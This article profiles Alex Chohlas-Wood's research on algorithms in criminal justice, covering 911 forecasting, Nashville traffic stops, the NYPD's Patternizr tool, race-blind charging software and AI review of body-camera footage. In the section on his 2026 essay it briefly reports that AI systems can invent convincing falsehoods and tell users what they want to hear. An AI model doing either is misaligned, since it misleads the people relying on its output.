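# Alex Chohlas-Wood: his career and his work on algorithms in criminal justice

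## Education, posts and main collaborators

Alex Chohlas-Wood is a computational social scientist. He uses large datasets to study how public agencies make decisions and builds software meant to improve those decisions. He is an assistant professor at New York University (NYU) and faculty co-director of the Computational Policy Lab (CPL), a research group founded by Sharad Goel, now a professor at Harvard. He was previously director of analytics at the New York City Police Department (NYPD), and most of his published work concerns criminal justice in the United States. His main projects are Patternizr, a program that helps police link crimes; software that hides race from prosecutors; and papers on how to judge whether an algorithm is fair.

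### Studio art, urban science and 911 calls

His NYU Steinhardt staff page, *Alex Chohlas-Wood*, lists a B.A. in studio art from Carleton College, an M.S. in applied urban science and informatics from NYU's Center for Urban Science and Progress (CUSP), and a Ph.D. in computational social science from Stanford University. Neither this page nor his other official biographies give years for the degrees, so the chronology has to come from dated papers and announcements.

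The earliest of these, *Mining 911 Calls in New York City* (Chohlas-Wood, Merali and colleagues, 2015), dates from his time at CUSP and addresses how the city's police assign patrol cars each week. A precinct typically has ten sectors, and its commander has a limited number of cars to divide among them. Commanders were relying on summary crime figures and their own judgement. The four authors had about nine million records of police responses from 2012 and 2013, plus 7.4 million complaints to 311, the city's non-emergency line.

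They first drew a 24-hour curve of calls for each area, day of the week and type of call (crime or not). A clustering algorithm then sorted the curves by shape into three groups. One held mostly non-crime calls that peak in working hours, another held crime calls that peak on weekday evenings, and the third held mainly crime calls late on weekend nights.

The forecasting model, which was more ambitious, estimated how many crime calls would come from each of 770 sectors. It used a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, in this case 100. After each day the authors added that day's calls to the data and retrained the model, as the department would have to do in practice. Forecasts for a whole day accounted for about 70% of the variation in calls, and forecasts for an eight-hour shift accounted for about 50%. The forecasts were too high for quiet sectors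 and too low for busy ones. Nearly all of the ten most useful inputs were averages or medians of past crime calls at the same time of day, so it is unclear how much the model adds to a figure that a commander could look up. The authors compared the model with a simpler regression and with a version trained only once, but not with such an average.

They also searched the map for areas where calls ran far above their usual level. For 4 July 2012, they found one in the part of Manhattan next to the fireworks barges on the Hudson. For the days that followed, they found one in an industrial stretch of Staten Island, where commercial alarms had caused a run of unfounded calls. All of this work concerns where and when people will need a patrol car, which is far less contentious than predicting who will commit a crime.

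Chohlas-Wood later ran analytics for the NYPD, whose calls he had studied. His biographies do not date that post either. The 2015 paper lists him only at CUSP, and by November 2018 he had left the NYPD and was at CPL, so he probably held the post mostly between those dates. His main collaborator at the NYPD was E.S. Levine, with whom he developed Patternizr. Their paper on it came out in 2019, after he had left.

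### The Computational Policy Lab

CPL began at Stanford and is now at Harvard Kennedy School, Harvard's school of public policy, so biographies of its members name either university depending on when they were written. The lab followed Goel, who was an assistant professor at Stanford in November 2018 and had moved to Harvard by August 2023, when Chohlas-Wood and several other members were still at Stanford. The lab still has a tie to Stanford through Stanford Impact Labs, a programme that funds applied social science, whose profile *Alex Chohlas-Wood* lists two investments in the lab.

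Chohlas-Wood has helped lead the Computational Policy Lab (CPL) since 2018, first as deputy director. He later became executive director, as the Shorenstein Center's *Alex Chohlas-Wood* records, and then faculty co-director alongside Goel. No dated source shows when his titles changed. The lab's staff page lists him with a Ph.D. and as an "incoming" assistant professor, so he had finished his Stanford doctorate before he started at NYU. He had started there by June 2025.

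### Traffic stops in Nashville

His first dated work at CPL is a report on the police in Nashville, Tennessee. The mayor's office had asked the Policing Project, a centre at NYU's law school, to examine the city's traffic stops, and the Policing Project worked with CPL on the statistics. According to the Policing Project's *Reevaluating Traffic Stops in Nashville*, two events prompted the request. In October 2016 a local group, Gideon's Army, published a report on racial disparities in the stops, and in February 2017 Jocques Clemmons died in a shooting during a stop. The police department replied to Gideon's Army that it sent more officers to places with more crime and more requests for help.

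In *An Analysis of the Metropolitan Nashville Police Department's Traffic Stop Practices* (2018), Chohlas-Wood, Goel and colleagues tested that answer against police records of stops and crimes from 2011 to 2017. In 2017 the department made about 246,000 stops, roughly one for every two residents of driving age. Relative to population, officers stopped Black drivers 44% more often than white drivers. The gap was 24% for moving violations, such as speeding, and 68% for non-moving violations, such as a broken tail light or an expired registration.

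Geography explained some of the gap. Parts of the city with similar rates of reported crime had similar rates of non-moving stops, whatever their racial make-up, which fits the department's account. But within the same police zone, the gap between Black and white drivers for non-moving violations was still 37%, down from 68%. Black drivers might have had more broken tail lights, officers might have treated similar drivers differently, or crime might have varied within a zone, so the researchers did not attribute the remaining gap to bias.

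Two legal concepts distinguish these possibilities, and both matter for the rest of Chohlas-Wood's work. *Disparate treatment* means treating otherwise similar people differently because of race, as when an officer pulls over a Black driver for a broken tail light but ignores the same fault on a white driver's car. *Disparate impact* means that a rule or practice that is neutral on its face burdens one group more than another. Sending patrols to high-crime areas is neutral on its face, but in Nashville it led to more stops of Black residents. A practice with a disparate impact may still be defensible if it does enough good, so it mattered whether the stops reduced crime.

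The authors found no sign that stops reduced crime. Between 2014 and 2017 the rate of stops fell by more than 40% while serious crime held roughly steady. An improving economy could have masked a benefit from the stops, so they also looked week by week at the department's roughly 2,000 smallest geographic units. Weeks with more stops than usual had about as much crime as other weeks.

Police choose where to go. If commanders send officers where they expect trouble, the extra crime in those places can offset any crime the officers prevent, so the data show no effect. The researchers adjusted for the previous week's crimes and stops and treated the remaining variation as if it were random, an assumption they called imperfect. A *randomised controlled trial*, in which researchers assign people, cases or places by chance to a new procedure or the usual one, would have solved this problem. The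 groups then differ at the outset only by luck, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the procedure if it is too large to be luck. There was no such trial in Nashville, but some of Chohlas-Wood's later projects included one.

The arrest and contraband figures do not depend on that assumption, and they are the more persuasive part of the case. Officers took someone into custody in only 1.6% of all stops, often over a licence or drugs. Non-moving stops led to a custodial arrest or the recovery of contraband 2.2% of the time, compared with 16% for investigatory stops, which require specific grounds for suspicion.

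Chohlas-Wood and colleagues concluded that the department could safely make fewer traffic stops, starting with those for non-moving violations. They estimated that cutting non-moving stops by 90% would spare drivers about 100,000 stops a year and reduce the overall gap between Black and white drivers from 44% to 28%. The change also looked manageable, because 125 officers, 17% of those active, had made half of the non-moving stops. They were more cautious about cutting stops for speeding and other moving violations, because traffic accidents per person had risen by roughly 60% since 2011 and fewer such stops might make the roads more dangerous.

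### Prosecutors, courts and language models

After Nashville, his work focused increasingly on prosecutors and courts. Much of it concerns the *charging decision*, when a prosecutor reviews the evidence after an arrest, including the police report, and decides whether to file criminal charges or drop the case. Disparate treatment here would mean deciding differently for two people with the same facts against them because of race. Race-blind charging aims to prevent this by having the prosecutor record a first decision based on a report with racial clues removed.

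Goel has been his most consistent co-author, working with him on the Nashville research, race-blind charging and the fairness papers. Julian Nyarko, a professor at Stanford Law School who studies law with computational methods, worked with them on race-blind charging and fairness. Joe Nudell, an engineer at the lab who came from Dropbox, worked with them on the charging software. Madison Coots, a former CPL data scientist who became a doctoral student at Harvard Kennedy School, is a co-author on fairness and on text-message reminders for people with court dates. Todd Rogers, a behavioural scientist at the same school, worked with them on the reminders.

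Several of the same people worked on LegalBench, a set of tests for how well large language models handle legal reasoning. The project started without Chohlas-Wood, when Guha, Ho and colleagues (2022) published a prototype, *LegalBench*, with 44 tasks. They organised the tasks around a scheme lawyers call IRAC: spot the *issue*, recall the *rule*, *apply* it to the facts and reach a *conclusion*. They then invited lawyers and computer scientists to contribute more tasks. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) published the full version, also titled *LegalBench*, in August 2023. Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and Goel were among its forty authors. With so many contributors, LegalBench is a small part of Chohlas-Wood's record, but it places him among researchers who were testing language models on legal work in 2023.

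### New York University and the Task Force on AI

Chohlas-Wood founded the Algorithms, Data, and Public Policy Technology (ADAPPT) Lab at NYU and directs it with Ravi Shroff, an NYU statistician who also co-wrote the Nashville report. The lab develops methods in AI and statistics and builds them into software for government partners. NYU Steinhardt's *Algorithms, Data, and Public Policy Technology Lab* lists two recent projects, one on race-blind charging and one on the "digital evidence explosion". Chohlas-Wood also teaches a course on generative AI for the social sciences, in which students use AI to classify texts, extract information from messy documents, analyse images and produce synthetic data. He still held the NYU post in November 2026, when he argued publicly for using AI in New York's policing, prosecutions and jails in *AI to Advance Criminal Justice Reform* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026).

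In 2025 the Council on Criminal Justice, a nonpartisan think tank whose members join by invitation, elected him a member. He also sits on its Task Force on Artificial Intelligence. The council announced the task force in June 2025, giving it 18 months to write principles and then practical standards (*Council Launches National Task Force to Guide Integration and Oversight of AI*, 2025). Nathan Hecht, a former chief justice of the Texas Supreme Court, chairs it. The other 14 original members include police and prison officials, an elected prosecutor, civil rights advocates and AI researchers.

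The task force published its principles in October 2025 and a guide for agencies in March 2026. According to the Council on Criminal Justice's *National Task Force Releases New Framework to Help Criminal Justice Agencies* (2026), an agency that follows the guide first asks whether it has the staff and expertise to run an AI tool. It then rates the tool's risk to matters such as due process and civil rights, and its likely benefit. Low-risk tools can go through the agency's ordinary process. Riskier ones need extra safeguards or further study, and the agency should avoid some tools entirely. The guide mainly covers purpose-built products that agencies buy through formal procurement. It largely excludes staff use of general chatbots for casework, and the task force recommended that each agency write a separate policy for that.

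In May 2026 the research organisation RAND produced *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* for the task force. It sorts AI tools by type, on the grounds that people often discuss and govern very different technologies as if they were one. In September the Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* applied the guide to three hypothetical decisions: whether police should let AI draft incident reports from body-camera audio, whether public defenders should use general-purpose AI for research and drafting, and how a state prison system should treat AI that classifies inmates. The case studies do not endorse or reject any product. Both publications are group work, so they are weak evidence of what Chohlas-Wood himself thinks.

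A short analysis from November 2025 is more clearly his own work and uses the same kind of data he had used ten years earlier. In January 2025 the NYPD promised to put two officers on each of the 150 subway trains that run between 9pm and 5am. *Using 911 Data to Understand Police Deployment* (Chohlas-Wood and Hall, 2025) checks that promise against the 911 records that New York publishes. Officers regularly radio their dispatcher to say where they are and what they are doing, and the 911 system logs each check-in as a "call" with a short code. The code 75M means that an officer is starting a patrol of a subway train. Chohlas-Wood and John Hall counted the late-night 75M entries for each month from September 2019 to June 2025.

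From February to June 2025 there were over 15,000 check-ins a month, more than double the monthly average for the whole preceding period. The authors took this to suggest that the city had done what it promised. It is hard to dispute that patrols increased, unless officers merely began to report them more faithfully. It is less certain that every train had its two officers. Fifteen thousand check-ins a month is about 500 a night, or more than three per train if they were spread evenly, but the monthly total doesn't show whether they were, or how many officers each check-in represented.

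## AI in policing: the Patternizr system and his proposals of 2026

Patternizr helps police find crime patterns, which are series of crimes they believe the same person or group committed. Once investigators link several crimes, a clue from one can help solve the others. In 2016 New Yorkers reported about 13,000 burglaries, 15,000 robberies and 44,000 grand larcenies (the more serious thefts). Investigators looked for patterns by reading a report and trying to remember similar ones, mostly from their own precinct, so they could easily miss a burglar who worked across several precincts.

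### How Patternizr ranks past crimes

In *A Recommendation Engine to Aid in Identifying Crime Patterns* (2019), Chohlas-Wood and Levine explain how the software works. An analyst opens the report of one crime, the *seed*, and presses a button marked "Patternize". The software then lists past crimes of the same type, ten at a time, with the most likely matches first. The analyst can filter the list, read any report beside the seed and decide which crimes belong together.

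To produce the ranking, the software compares crimes two at a time and calculates several dozen measures of similarity for each pair. Some concern place and time, such as the distance and number of days between the crimes. Others concern the method, such as the weapon and type of premises, or the suspects, such as their number, height and weight. The rest compare the wording of the reports.

A match on a rare detail counts for more than a match on a common one, because common details often coincide by accident. Suppose that one robbery in ten involves a knife and one in a thousand involves a hypodermic needle. Two unrelated robberies will both involve a knife about once in a hundred pairs, but both will involve a needle only once in a million, so a match on the needle is much better evidence that the same person committed both. Similarly, two crimes an hour apart look more alike if few crimes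 happen at that time of day, and a shared word counts for more if it is unusual.

The developers trained a random forest for each crime type to turn these measures into one score between 0 and 1. A random forest combines many decision trees, and Chohlas-Wood had used the same method to forecast 911 calls. Trees suit the task because the importance of one clue can depend on another. For example, distance should matter more for pickpocketing than for shoplifting, because pickpockets may work a single street corner while shoplifters range across the city.

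The developers trained the models on about 10,000 patterns per crime type from 2006 to 2015. Investigators had identified some of these by hand, and the developers inferred others from arrests of one person for several similar crimes within two days. The models also needed examples of unrelated crimes, but most randomly chosen pairs are far apart in place and time, and a model trained on them would learn little except that nearby crimes go together. The developers therefore included many unrelated crimes that had happened close to a pattern crime. For each pattern crime, they took 2% of the unrelated crimes within 3,500 feet and 0.1% of those within 80 days. They adjusted these limits by trial and error until the models gave other details about as much weight as distance and time.

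In one case, an analyst was examining a robbery in her precinct in which a thief stealing power drills from a shop had injured an employee with a hypodermic needle. Patternizr returned a robbery from a distant precinct, where someone stealing a drill had threatened an employee with a needle. The crimes were similar in weapon, time and type of robbery, and the reports shared words such as "drill" and "needle". Investigators linked both robberies to two larcenies, and police arrested a suspect who later pleaded guilty to larceny and felony assault.

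### Test results and use

For each crime type, the developers tested the software on 150 patterns kept out of the training data. They chose one crime from each pattern as the seed and checked where the others ranked. A pattern counted as fully rebuilt if all its other crimes ranked above every unrelated crime.

| Crime type | Patterns fully rebuilt | Patterns with a match in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
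| Burglary | 37% | 82% |
| Robbery | 26% | 78% |
| Grand larceny | 27% | 76% |

Chohlas-Wood and Levine think these figures understate the software's accuracy, because some of the "unrelated" crimes were probably real matches that investigators had missed. That is plausible, but people had already found the test patterns without the software, so those patterns may be easier to find than average. The figures are weaker evidence of how well the software finds the scattered patterns that investigators tend to miss.

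The developers also compared Patternizr with a simple rule that stood in for an investigator. The rule ranked reports from the seed's precinct by how close they were to it in time. Patternizr usually ranked the true matches higher. The comparison did not include actual investigators, who would also use judgement and memory.

The NYPD launched Patternizr in December 2016. During 2017 it hired about 100 civilian crime analysts, who learned to use the software in their daily work. Between January and July 2018, staff ran about 400 crimes a week through it, roughly 30% of the burglaries, robberies and grand larcenies the department recorded. Analysts used it to create more than 90 preliminary patterns a week. The project cost little because both developers were already on staff. According to INFORMS's *NYPD deploys pattern-recognition software to nab thieves* (2019), Chohlas-Wood saw Patternizr's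 main advantage as sparing analysts and detectives legwork, so they could apply their expertise to a much shorter list.

The evaluation did not measure Patternizr's effect on crime or wrongful arrests. The developers also did not report how many of the preliminary patterns passed review by the department's specialist units, which would have been a fairly easy check on how well the software worked in practice.

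### Race and the crime data

The developers took three precautions against racial bias. They withheld suspects' race and gender from the models, a practice that Chohlas-Wood later questioned in his work on fairness. They also divided the city into about 11 squares, each more than nine miles wide, and gave the models only this coarse location so that they could not use a neighbourhood as a proxy for race. Finally, they relied on human review by analysts and specialist units, who had to accept a link before it became an official pattern.

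The second precaution is weaker than it sounds, because the models also received figures from a heat map of the city showing how common crime was at each location. Those figures could still be a clue to the kind of neighbourhood, and so to its racial make-up.

To check the result, the developers drew 5 to 10 million pairs for each crime type and looked at those with a score above 0.5. No racial group appeared in the suspect descriptions for those pairs more often than in random pairs.

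In *A Bias-Free Predictive Policing Tool?*, Griffard (2019), a fellow at the Legal Aid Society, which represents defendants in New York, objected that the crime data Patternizr relies on carry racial disparities. She noted that 60.5% of people the NYPD arrested for robbery in 2018 were Black, compared with 24.3% of the city's residents. She attributed the over-representation partly to heavier policing and partly to biased reporting, for instance by shop staff who watch Black customers more closely. If Black suspects are over-represented in the database, Patternizr will point to them more often, even though it does not use race as an input.

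The developers can't answer this objection with their check, because the random pairs come from the same database, so any group over-represented there is over-represented in the pairs too. The check is good evidence that high scores do not *add* to the imbalance. It does not show whether the software's mistakes fall more heavily on one group, because that would require knowing which suggested links were wrong. It also leaves out some of the results analysts see, because they get the highest-ranked crimes even when the scores are below 0.5.

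It is uncertain how much the data distort Patternizr, and the arrest figures alone do not settle the question. One of Griffard's main examples is a study of drug crime in Oakland, California, where police records reflected where officers had looked for drugs. Police usually learn of robberies and burglaries from victims, so patrols have less influence on those records. Griffard acknowledged that there is less research on the causes of racial disparities in victim-reported crime.

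Griffard's concerns about human review are stronger. Analysts still see race in the reports, and they may trust a computer's suggestion too readily. If the suspects' race also matches, an analyst may treat that as confirmation and stop looking for evidence against the link. Race can also enter the score through free text, in phrases such as "dark complexion". Griffard found no sign that anyone outside the NYPD had assessed the software, and she called for an independent audit. She also argued that a Patternizr score should not count towards probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest or search, because it only repackages facts already in the police reports.

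### The 2026 essay: start with stalled reforms

Chohlas-Wood returned to police technology in February 2026 with *How To Deploy AI To Improve Policing in New York*, an essay for the policy publication Vital City. He wrote that, as of March 2025, the NYPD's official position was that it had not permanently adopted any new AI system since Patternizr.

He argues that the department should start by using AI to advance several stalled reforms in New York, rather than try to catch up by buying tools to fight crime. Crime is already falling, and federal immigration agents' use of phone tracking and spyware has made Americans nervous about police AI. Using AI this way would help residents and give the department practice in writing sound rules before it tries more dangerous uses.

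His first example is B-HEARD, a programme that has diverted some mental health calls to 911 away from the police since 2021. He says it diverts 0.01% of the city's calls, compared with 9% in Minneapolis. AI could search old calls for missed opportunities and test new criteria on them. It could also simulate callers to train call takers, and later check how well staff apply the criteria. He concedes that the main constraint is a shortage of staff to answer the diverted calls, which technology is unlikely to do much to fix, so the proposal matters only if the city hires more of them.

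The second example is body-camera footage. As of 2019 the NYPD was recording roughly 17,500 hours of video every week, which would take more than 400 people working full time to watch. He proposes that AI review all of it and pick out short clips of good and bad conduct, leaving any decision about discipline to human supervisors.

In 2013 a federal court found the NYPD's stop-and-frisk practices unconstitutional and appointed a monitor to oversee reforms. Twelve years later, the department had still not reached substantial compliance, according to the NYPD Monitor's *2025 End of Year Monitor Update* (2026).

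Chohlas-Wood warns that even reform-minded uses of AI carry risks. Police could turn the software into a covert surveillance tool, and companies could train commercial models on sensitive footage. AI systems can reproduce biases in their training data, invent convincing falsehoods or tell users what they want to hear, and people can use AI to fake images and video. Officers may use tools without permission. In 2020 BuzzFeed reported that more than 40 members of the NYPD had signed up for free trials of Clearview AI, a facial recognition service, and run over 11,000 searches. The department temporarily blocked chatbots and web addresses ending in "ai", which he calls shortsighted because staff can use their own phones.

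All of these risks come from how public agencies and their suppliers use AI. The essay is about one police department, so it does not show how he views other dangers, such as loss of control over advanced AI.

He is wary of leaving the field to vendors, which he says lack incentives to serve the public interest. He wants the NYPD to rebuild the in-house expertise it had ten years ago by hiring civilian technologists and keeping talented officers. He also wants it to seek help from universities and from bodies such as the Task Force on AI, on which he sits. He says the department should put new tools through a rigorous trial before adopting them permanently, and should show the public how it uses them.

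### Three cases for testing first

His strongest evidence for testing before adoption is a trial of Draft One, a product from the body-camera maker Axon that drafts police reports from camera audio. He notes that Axon claims it cuts report-writing time by 50%. For *No Man's Hand* (2024), Adams, Barter and colleagues randomly assigned 85 officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, to use Draft One or write reports as usual. They timed 755 reports and found no significant time saving.

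The main estimate was a saving of 30 minutes per report, but a few extremely long reports made it so uncertain that the true effect could have been a large saving or a sizeable delay. A supplementary analysis that gave those reports less influence had a narrower margin of error, from about 20% faster to 20% slower, which rules out a halving of the time. The trial covered one department and a 2024 product built on GPT-4, and language models have improved greatly since then. But Adams and colleagues suggest that much of the work lies in entering data about people and property, which a better draft of the narrative would not remove. The EFF, a digital rights group, reported that police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial because it did not save significant time.

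The next case is a 30-day pilot of Evolv weapons scanners at 20 New York subway stations in 2024. Then-mayor Eric Adams had praised the technology in advance, which Chohlas-Wood says made the test look like a formality. Chohlas-Wood and City & State's *These supersmart metal detectors recovered 12 knives in one month!* (2024) both report 12 knives, no guns and 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans. The NYPD released these figures only after repeated requests from the press. Its brief statement omitted how long each screening took, how many officers the scanners needed and how many riders refused, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. The results give a usable false-alarm rate of about 4%, but they can't show how often the scanners miss a gun, since nobody knows whether anyone carried one past them.

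The last case, about secrecy, is the NYPD's pilot of Truleo, software that analyses body-camera audio to rate officers' conduct. The company's co-founder told ProPublica that the department signed up in October 2023. More than two years later, Chohlas-Wood wrote, the department had not published results or said whether it would continue.

The NYPD's *Body Worn Cameras* (2026), a policy the department revised two weeks before his essay, says that the cameras themselves use no video analytics. That assurance would not cover Truleo, which analyzes recordings afterwards.

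### Can AI make body cameras work for reform?

The best support for his body-camera proposal came after the essay. For *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?*, Voigt, Camp and colleagues (2026) worked with the court's monitor to analyse the language in NYPD footage, partly to find stops that officers had failed to report. An officer who detains someone must have reasonable suspicion and must document the stop, but manual audits in recent years found that 27% to 41% of stops went unreported.

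The researchers trained models on 2,858 encounters that the monitor's team and retired judges had already assessed. Rob Voigt and Jennifer Eberhardt, two of the researchers, reported in Vital City that the models were about 80% accurate at distinguishing stops from encounters in which the person was free to leave. Other models, which judged whether officers had acted constitutionally during stops, were over 70% accurate.

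Those rates are too low to justify discipline but high enough to help auditors choose which videos to review. The researchers say that the models should not replace human judgement. They estimate that reviewing the highest-scoring 1% of videos would uncover thousands of undocumented stops a month. Chohlas-Wood had proposed a similar approach, in which software narrows the search and people make the decisions.

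The study also found problems that the department's own records would not reveal. When officers had documented asking for consent to a search, the word "search" came up in only 46% of encounters and "consent" in 13%. Officers often asked "can I check" instead, which can obscure what the person is agreeing to. For stops that officers had mislabelled as casual encounters, the models' estimated probability of unconstitutional conduct was 16% to 26% higher when the civilian was Black or Hispanic. Correctly documented stops had little or no such gap.

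Evidence that AI review changes officers' behaviour is more mixed. *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports randomised trials in two large US departments. Substandard conduct fell significantly in the department under a court-supervised reform agreement, while highly professional interactions became more common in the one without outside oversight. *AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers*, a six-month randomised study of Truleo in two smaller Arizona departments, found no significant gain in professionalism. Use of force fell significantly in one department, but the combined results were less certain. Truleo also produced the study's professionalism ratings, so a higher rating could partly mean that officers had learned which behaviour the software rates highly.

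Civil liberties groups have a different objection. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P., 2023), a New York privacy group, warned that the Truleo pilot would turn body cameras from an accountability tool into mass surveillance. The risk is real because the cameras record everyone officers meet, and NYPD policy already allows staff to run stills from the footage through facial recognition. Software bought to assess officers could also make it easier to search the footage for civilians.

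Chohlas-Wood acknowledges this danger and relies on careful design, sound policies and openness to contain it. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil liberties evaluation of Truleo by scholars at Vanderbilt University and the Policing Project, also sees promise in AI review, but goes further by calling for democratic authorisation before any deployment. It doubts that the technology will achieve its potential while police alone control the footage. The NYPD's record on Truleo and Evolv supports this position, as does the Stanford-led study, whose findings became public because a court-appointed monitor was involved and filed the report with the court.

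AI review could expose far more unreported stops, but even with outside access, supervisors would still have to discipline or retrain the officers responsible. The NYPD Monitor lists a lack of meaningful accountability among the main obstacles to compliance, alongside unlawful stops and underreporting, and says that the city and the department have known what they need to correct.

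## Hiding race from prosecutors: the software, the law and the trial

Patternizr's developers left race out of their models' inputs. Hiding race from a prosecutor is harder, because police reports are written in ordinary prose, where a name, a street or a hairstyle can reveal a suspect's race almost as clearly as the word "Black". Race-blind charging relies on software to find and hide those clues.

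### Two reviews of the same case

*Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the redaction with a fictional report. Lucy Johnson tells Officer Lee that a Black man with brown hair and a black jacket assaulted her in Midtown, next to her home. The redacted version calls her "Victim 1" throughout and Lee "Officer 1", and replaces the man's race, his hair colour and the neighbourhood with neutral labels. It keeps the black jacket because that is not a clue to his race.

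The numbered labels let a prosecutor follow who did what to whom, which would be difficult if black bars covered every name. The software hides officers' names because a prosecutor may remember where an officer is stationed. It leaves people's sex visible, since that can help a prosecutor judge whether a fight was one-sided.

In the original procedure, the prosecutor read the redacted report on the first working morning after the suspect was booked into jail, before speaking to any officers. She also saw the proposed charges and basic details such as age, height and weight. She then chose "charge", "probably charge", "probably discharge" or "discharge", and gave a brief reason. A day or two later she reviewed the complete file and made the final decision. If it differed from her blind decision, she had to explain why in writing.

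Prosecutors don't see photographs and video until the full review because it is hard to hide race in a picture and keep the evidence useful. According to Poggio's *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif* (2025), Chohlas-Wood accepts that this could be a significant drawback as phones and surveillance cameras produce more footage. He expects such evidence to be crucial in some types of case but not very important in many others.

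Prosecutors therefore eventually learn the suspect's race, which is one of the objections of Brendon Woods, Alameda County's chief public defender. The written explanation is meant to make them pause before changing their minds. This is a modest safeguard, because the full file usually contains new evidence that a prosecutor swayed by race could cite as the reason.

### The San Francisco pilot

The Computational Policy Lab's *Mitigating bias in charging decisions with automated race redaction* identifies San Francisco's district attorney's office as the software's test site, which the 2021 paper does not name. District attorney George Gascón introduced the software there in 2019, and prosecutors completed just over 400 blind reviews of felony cases. The pandemic and changes in leadership then ended the experiment.

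This first version relied mainly on handwritten rules. It had a list of every street and neighbourhood in the city, but it hid a street name only after a number or before a word such as "road". Otherwise, it would have deleted every use of "main" to catch "Main Street". Other rules distinguished "black" describing a man from "black" describing a car. The software found people's names using the list of participants in each report, and used named entity recognition, a technique for spotting names in text, to catch anyone missing from the list.

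To check the results, a member of the research team redacted 30 reports by hand. The software made 97% of the redactions the person made (its recall), and 93% of its redactions were correct (its precision).

The team also tested how well a reader could still guess whether a suspect was Black. They measured this with AUC, a score for how well a guesser tells two groups apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

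| Guesser and information | AUC |
|---|---|
| Model with the full file, minus the suspect's recorded race | 0.92 |
| Model with the redacted file | 0.75 |
| Person comparing two redacted files | 0.70 |
| Person reading one redacted file at a time | 0.65 |
| Model with only the alleged offence | 0.63 |

A prosecutor has to know the alleged offence, so 0.63 is roughly the lowest score that redaction could achieve. The researcher, who had practised on 15 reports, did not do significantly better than that, but the model did, so some clues survived. Some may have come from details that the prosecutor also saw, such as age or a gang flag, rather than from the narrative. A prosecutor with years of experience might also guess better than the researcher. Even so, the large fall from 0.92 is good evidence that the redaction works.

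The pilot provides much weaker evidence on whether redaction makes charging fairer. Prosecutors eventually charged 57% of the cases that had a blind review and 52% of the others. After adjusting for differences between the cases and the prosecutors, Chohlas-Wood and his co-authors estimated that blind review multiplied the odds of a charge by 0.9. The margin of error ran from 0.6 to 1.4, so blind review could have substantially lowered or raised the odds.

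The results by race were no clearer. With blind review, the charging rate was lower for Black suspects (52%, versus 56% without it) but higher for Hispanic suspects (68%, versus 51%). The researchers had inferred Hispanic ethnicity partly from names. In the adjusted analysis, the effect of blind review did not differ significantly between racial groups, but with so few cases, the analysis could easily have missed a difference.

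Assignment was not fully random either. The team picked up to 20 cases a day at random, but a supervisor could reassign them and prosecutors could skip the blind review. The researchers had also found little sign of disparate treatment for the software to reduce. In the six years before the pilot, the office had charged Black and Hispanic suspects at about the same rate as white suspects in similar cases.

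Research elsewhere on racial bias among prosecutors is mixed. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite a study of 36,659 people in the federal system that traced much of the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences to prosecutors' initial charges. They also cite an experiment in which prosecutors read invented cases and showed no racial bias.

### Could blinding make prosecutors harsher?

Prosecutors recommended charges in 68% of cases at the blind stage but finally charged 57%. They changed their decision in about a third of cases, mostly from charging to dismissing. The authors suggest that prosecutors may have expected the full file to contain more incriminating evidence than it did, or chosen "charge" when unsure to avoid having to justify reversing a dismissal later. A more worrying possibility is that removing names and personal details made prosecutors less sympathetic.

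A related objection is that some prosecutors use their knowledge of race to correct for bias earlier in the system. In *Justice without Sight?*, Tambornino cites Hannah Shaffer's study of 336,000 cases in North Carolina. Prosecutors who attributed racial disparities to bias had lower imprisonment rates for Black defendants with criminal records than for similar white defendants. Race-blind charging could prevent such corrections.

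The full review limits this risk because prosecutors can still take race into account there, but so can biased prosecutors. Shaffer's finding concerns imprisonment, which depends on many decisions after the first charge, so it is only indirect evidence about blind charging. Some public defenders want prosecutors to treat race as a mitigating factor, while Jeff Reisig, the district attorney of Yolo County, California, says race should not matter in most cases.

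### From Yolo County to a state law

Reisig adopted the software in 2021, and his office built it directly into its case management system. In *Race Blind Charging* (2022), the Yolo County District Attorney's Office said it believed no other prosecutor had done this. The lab supplied the software free in exchange for data on charging decisions. Reisig later told Poggio that the data showed no statistically significant difference in charging by race. That is reassuring about his office, but it does not show whether the software made any difference.

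California's legislature used Yolo's system as the model for Assembly Bill 2778 (AB 2778), which it passed unanimously in 2022. Since 1 January 2025, the law has required prosecutors across the state to make a blind decision before the full review. If their decision changes afterwards, they must document and explain the change. They must also keep data for researchers. The law sets no penalty for failing to comply.

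Opponents of the bill had doubted that it addressed a real problem, according to the Daily Journal's *Guide for 'race blind' charging decisions suggests artificial intelligence* (2024). The San Francisco results give that doubt some support, though they cover only one office.

Prosecutors may exempt several kinds of case, including homicides, domestic violence, sex crimes, gang crimes and fights caught on video. They may also exempt hate crimes, where hiding race could hide the motive.

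A larger limitation is that the blind decision covers only whether to charge someone at all. Under the law, prosecutors choose the individual charges and any sentence enhancements later, when they can see the full file (Commission on State Mandates, *Race-Blind Charging*, 2026). The federal study found that the disparities came mainly from charges with mandatory minimum sentences, and California's procedure does not hide race when prosecutors choose such charges.

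Public defenders also object that the law acts too late. San Francisco's public defender told Poggio that police are far more likely to stop and arrest Black and brown people, so bias has already shaped the cases that reach a prosecutor. Chohlas-Wood agrees that blind charging will not fix disparities in arrests. The 2021 paper adds that even perfectly blind decisions can have a disparate impact. If prosecutors charge crack cocaine cases more readily than powder cocaine cases, the burden falls more heavily on minorities, who make up a larger share of crack users.

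### Rebuilding the software with language models

The rules written for San Francisco would not work across a state with about 600 law enforcement agencies, each with its own forms and place names. The lab therefore rebuilt the software around large language models. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes the new version, called bc2.

The software first converts the whole report, including scanned pages, into text. A language model, GPT-4.1, then finds the narrative passages and, in a separate request, replaces the racial clues with labels. The model can use context to distinguish the name "Will" from the verb, so nobody has to write a rule to do so. A running list of the people already identified keeps their labels consistent across long or multiple documents.

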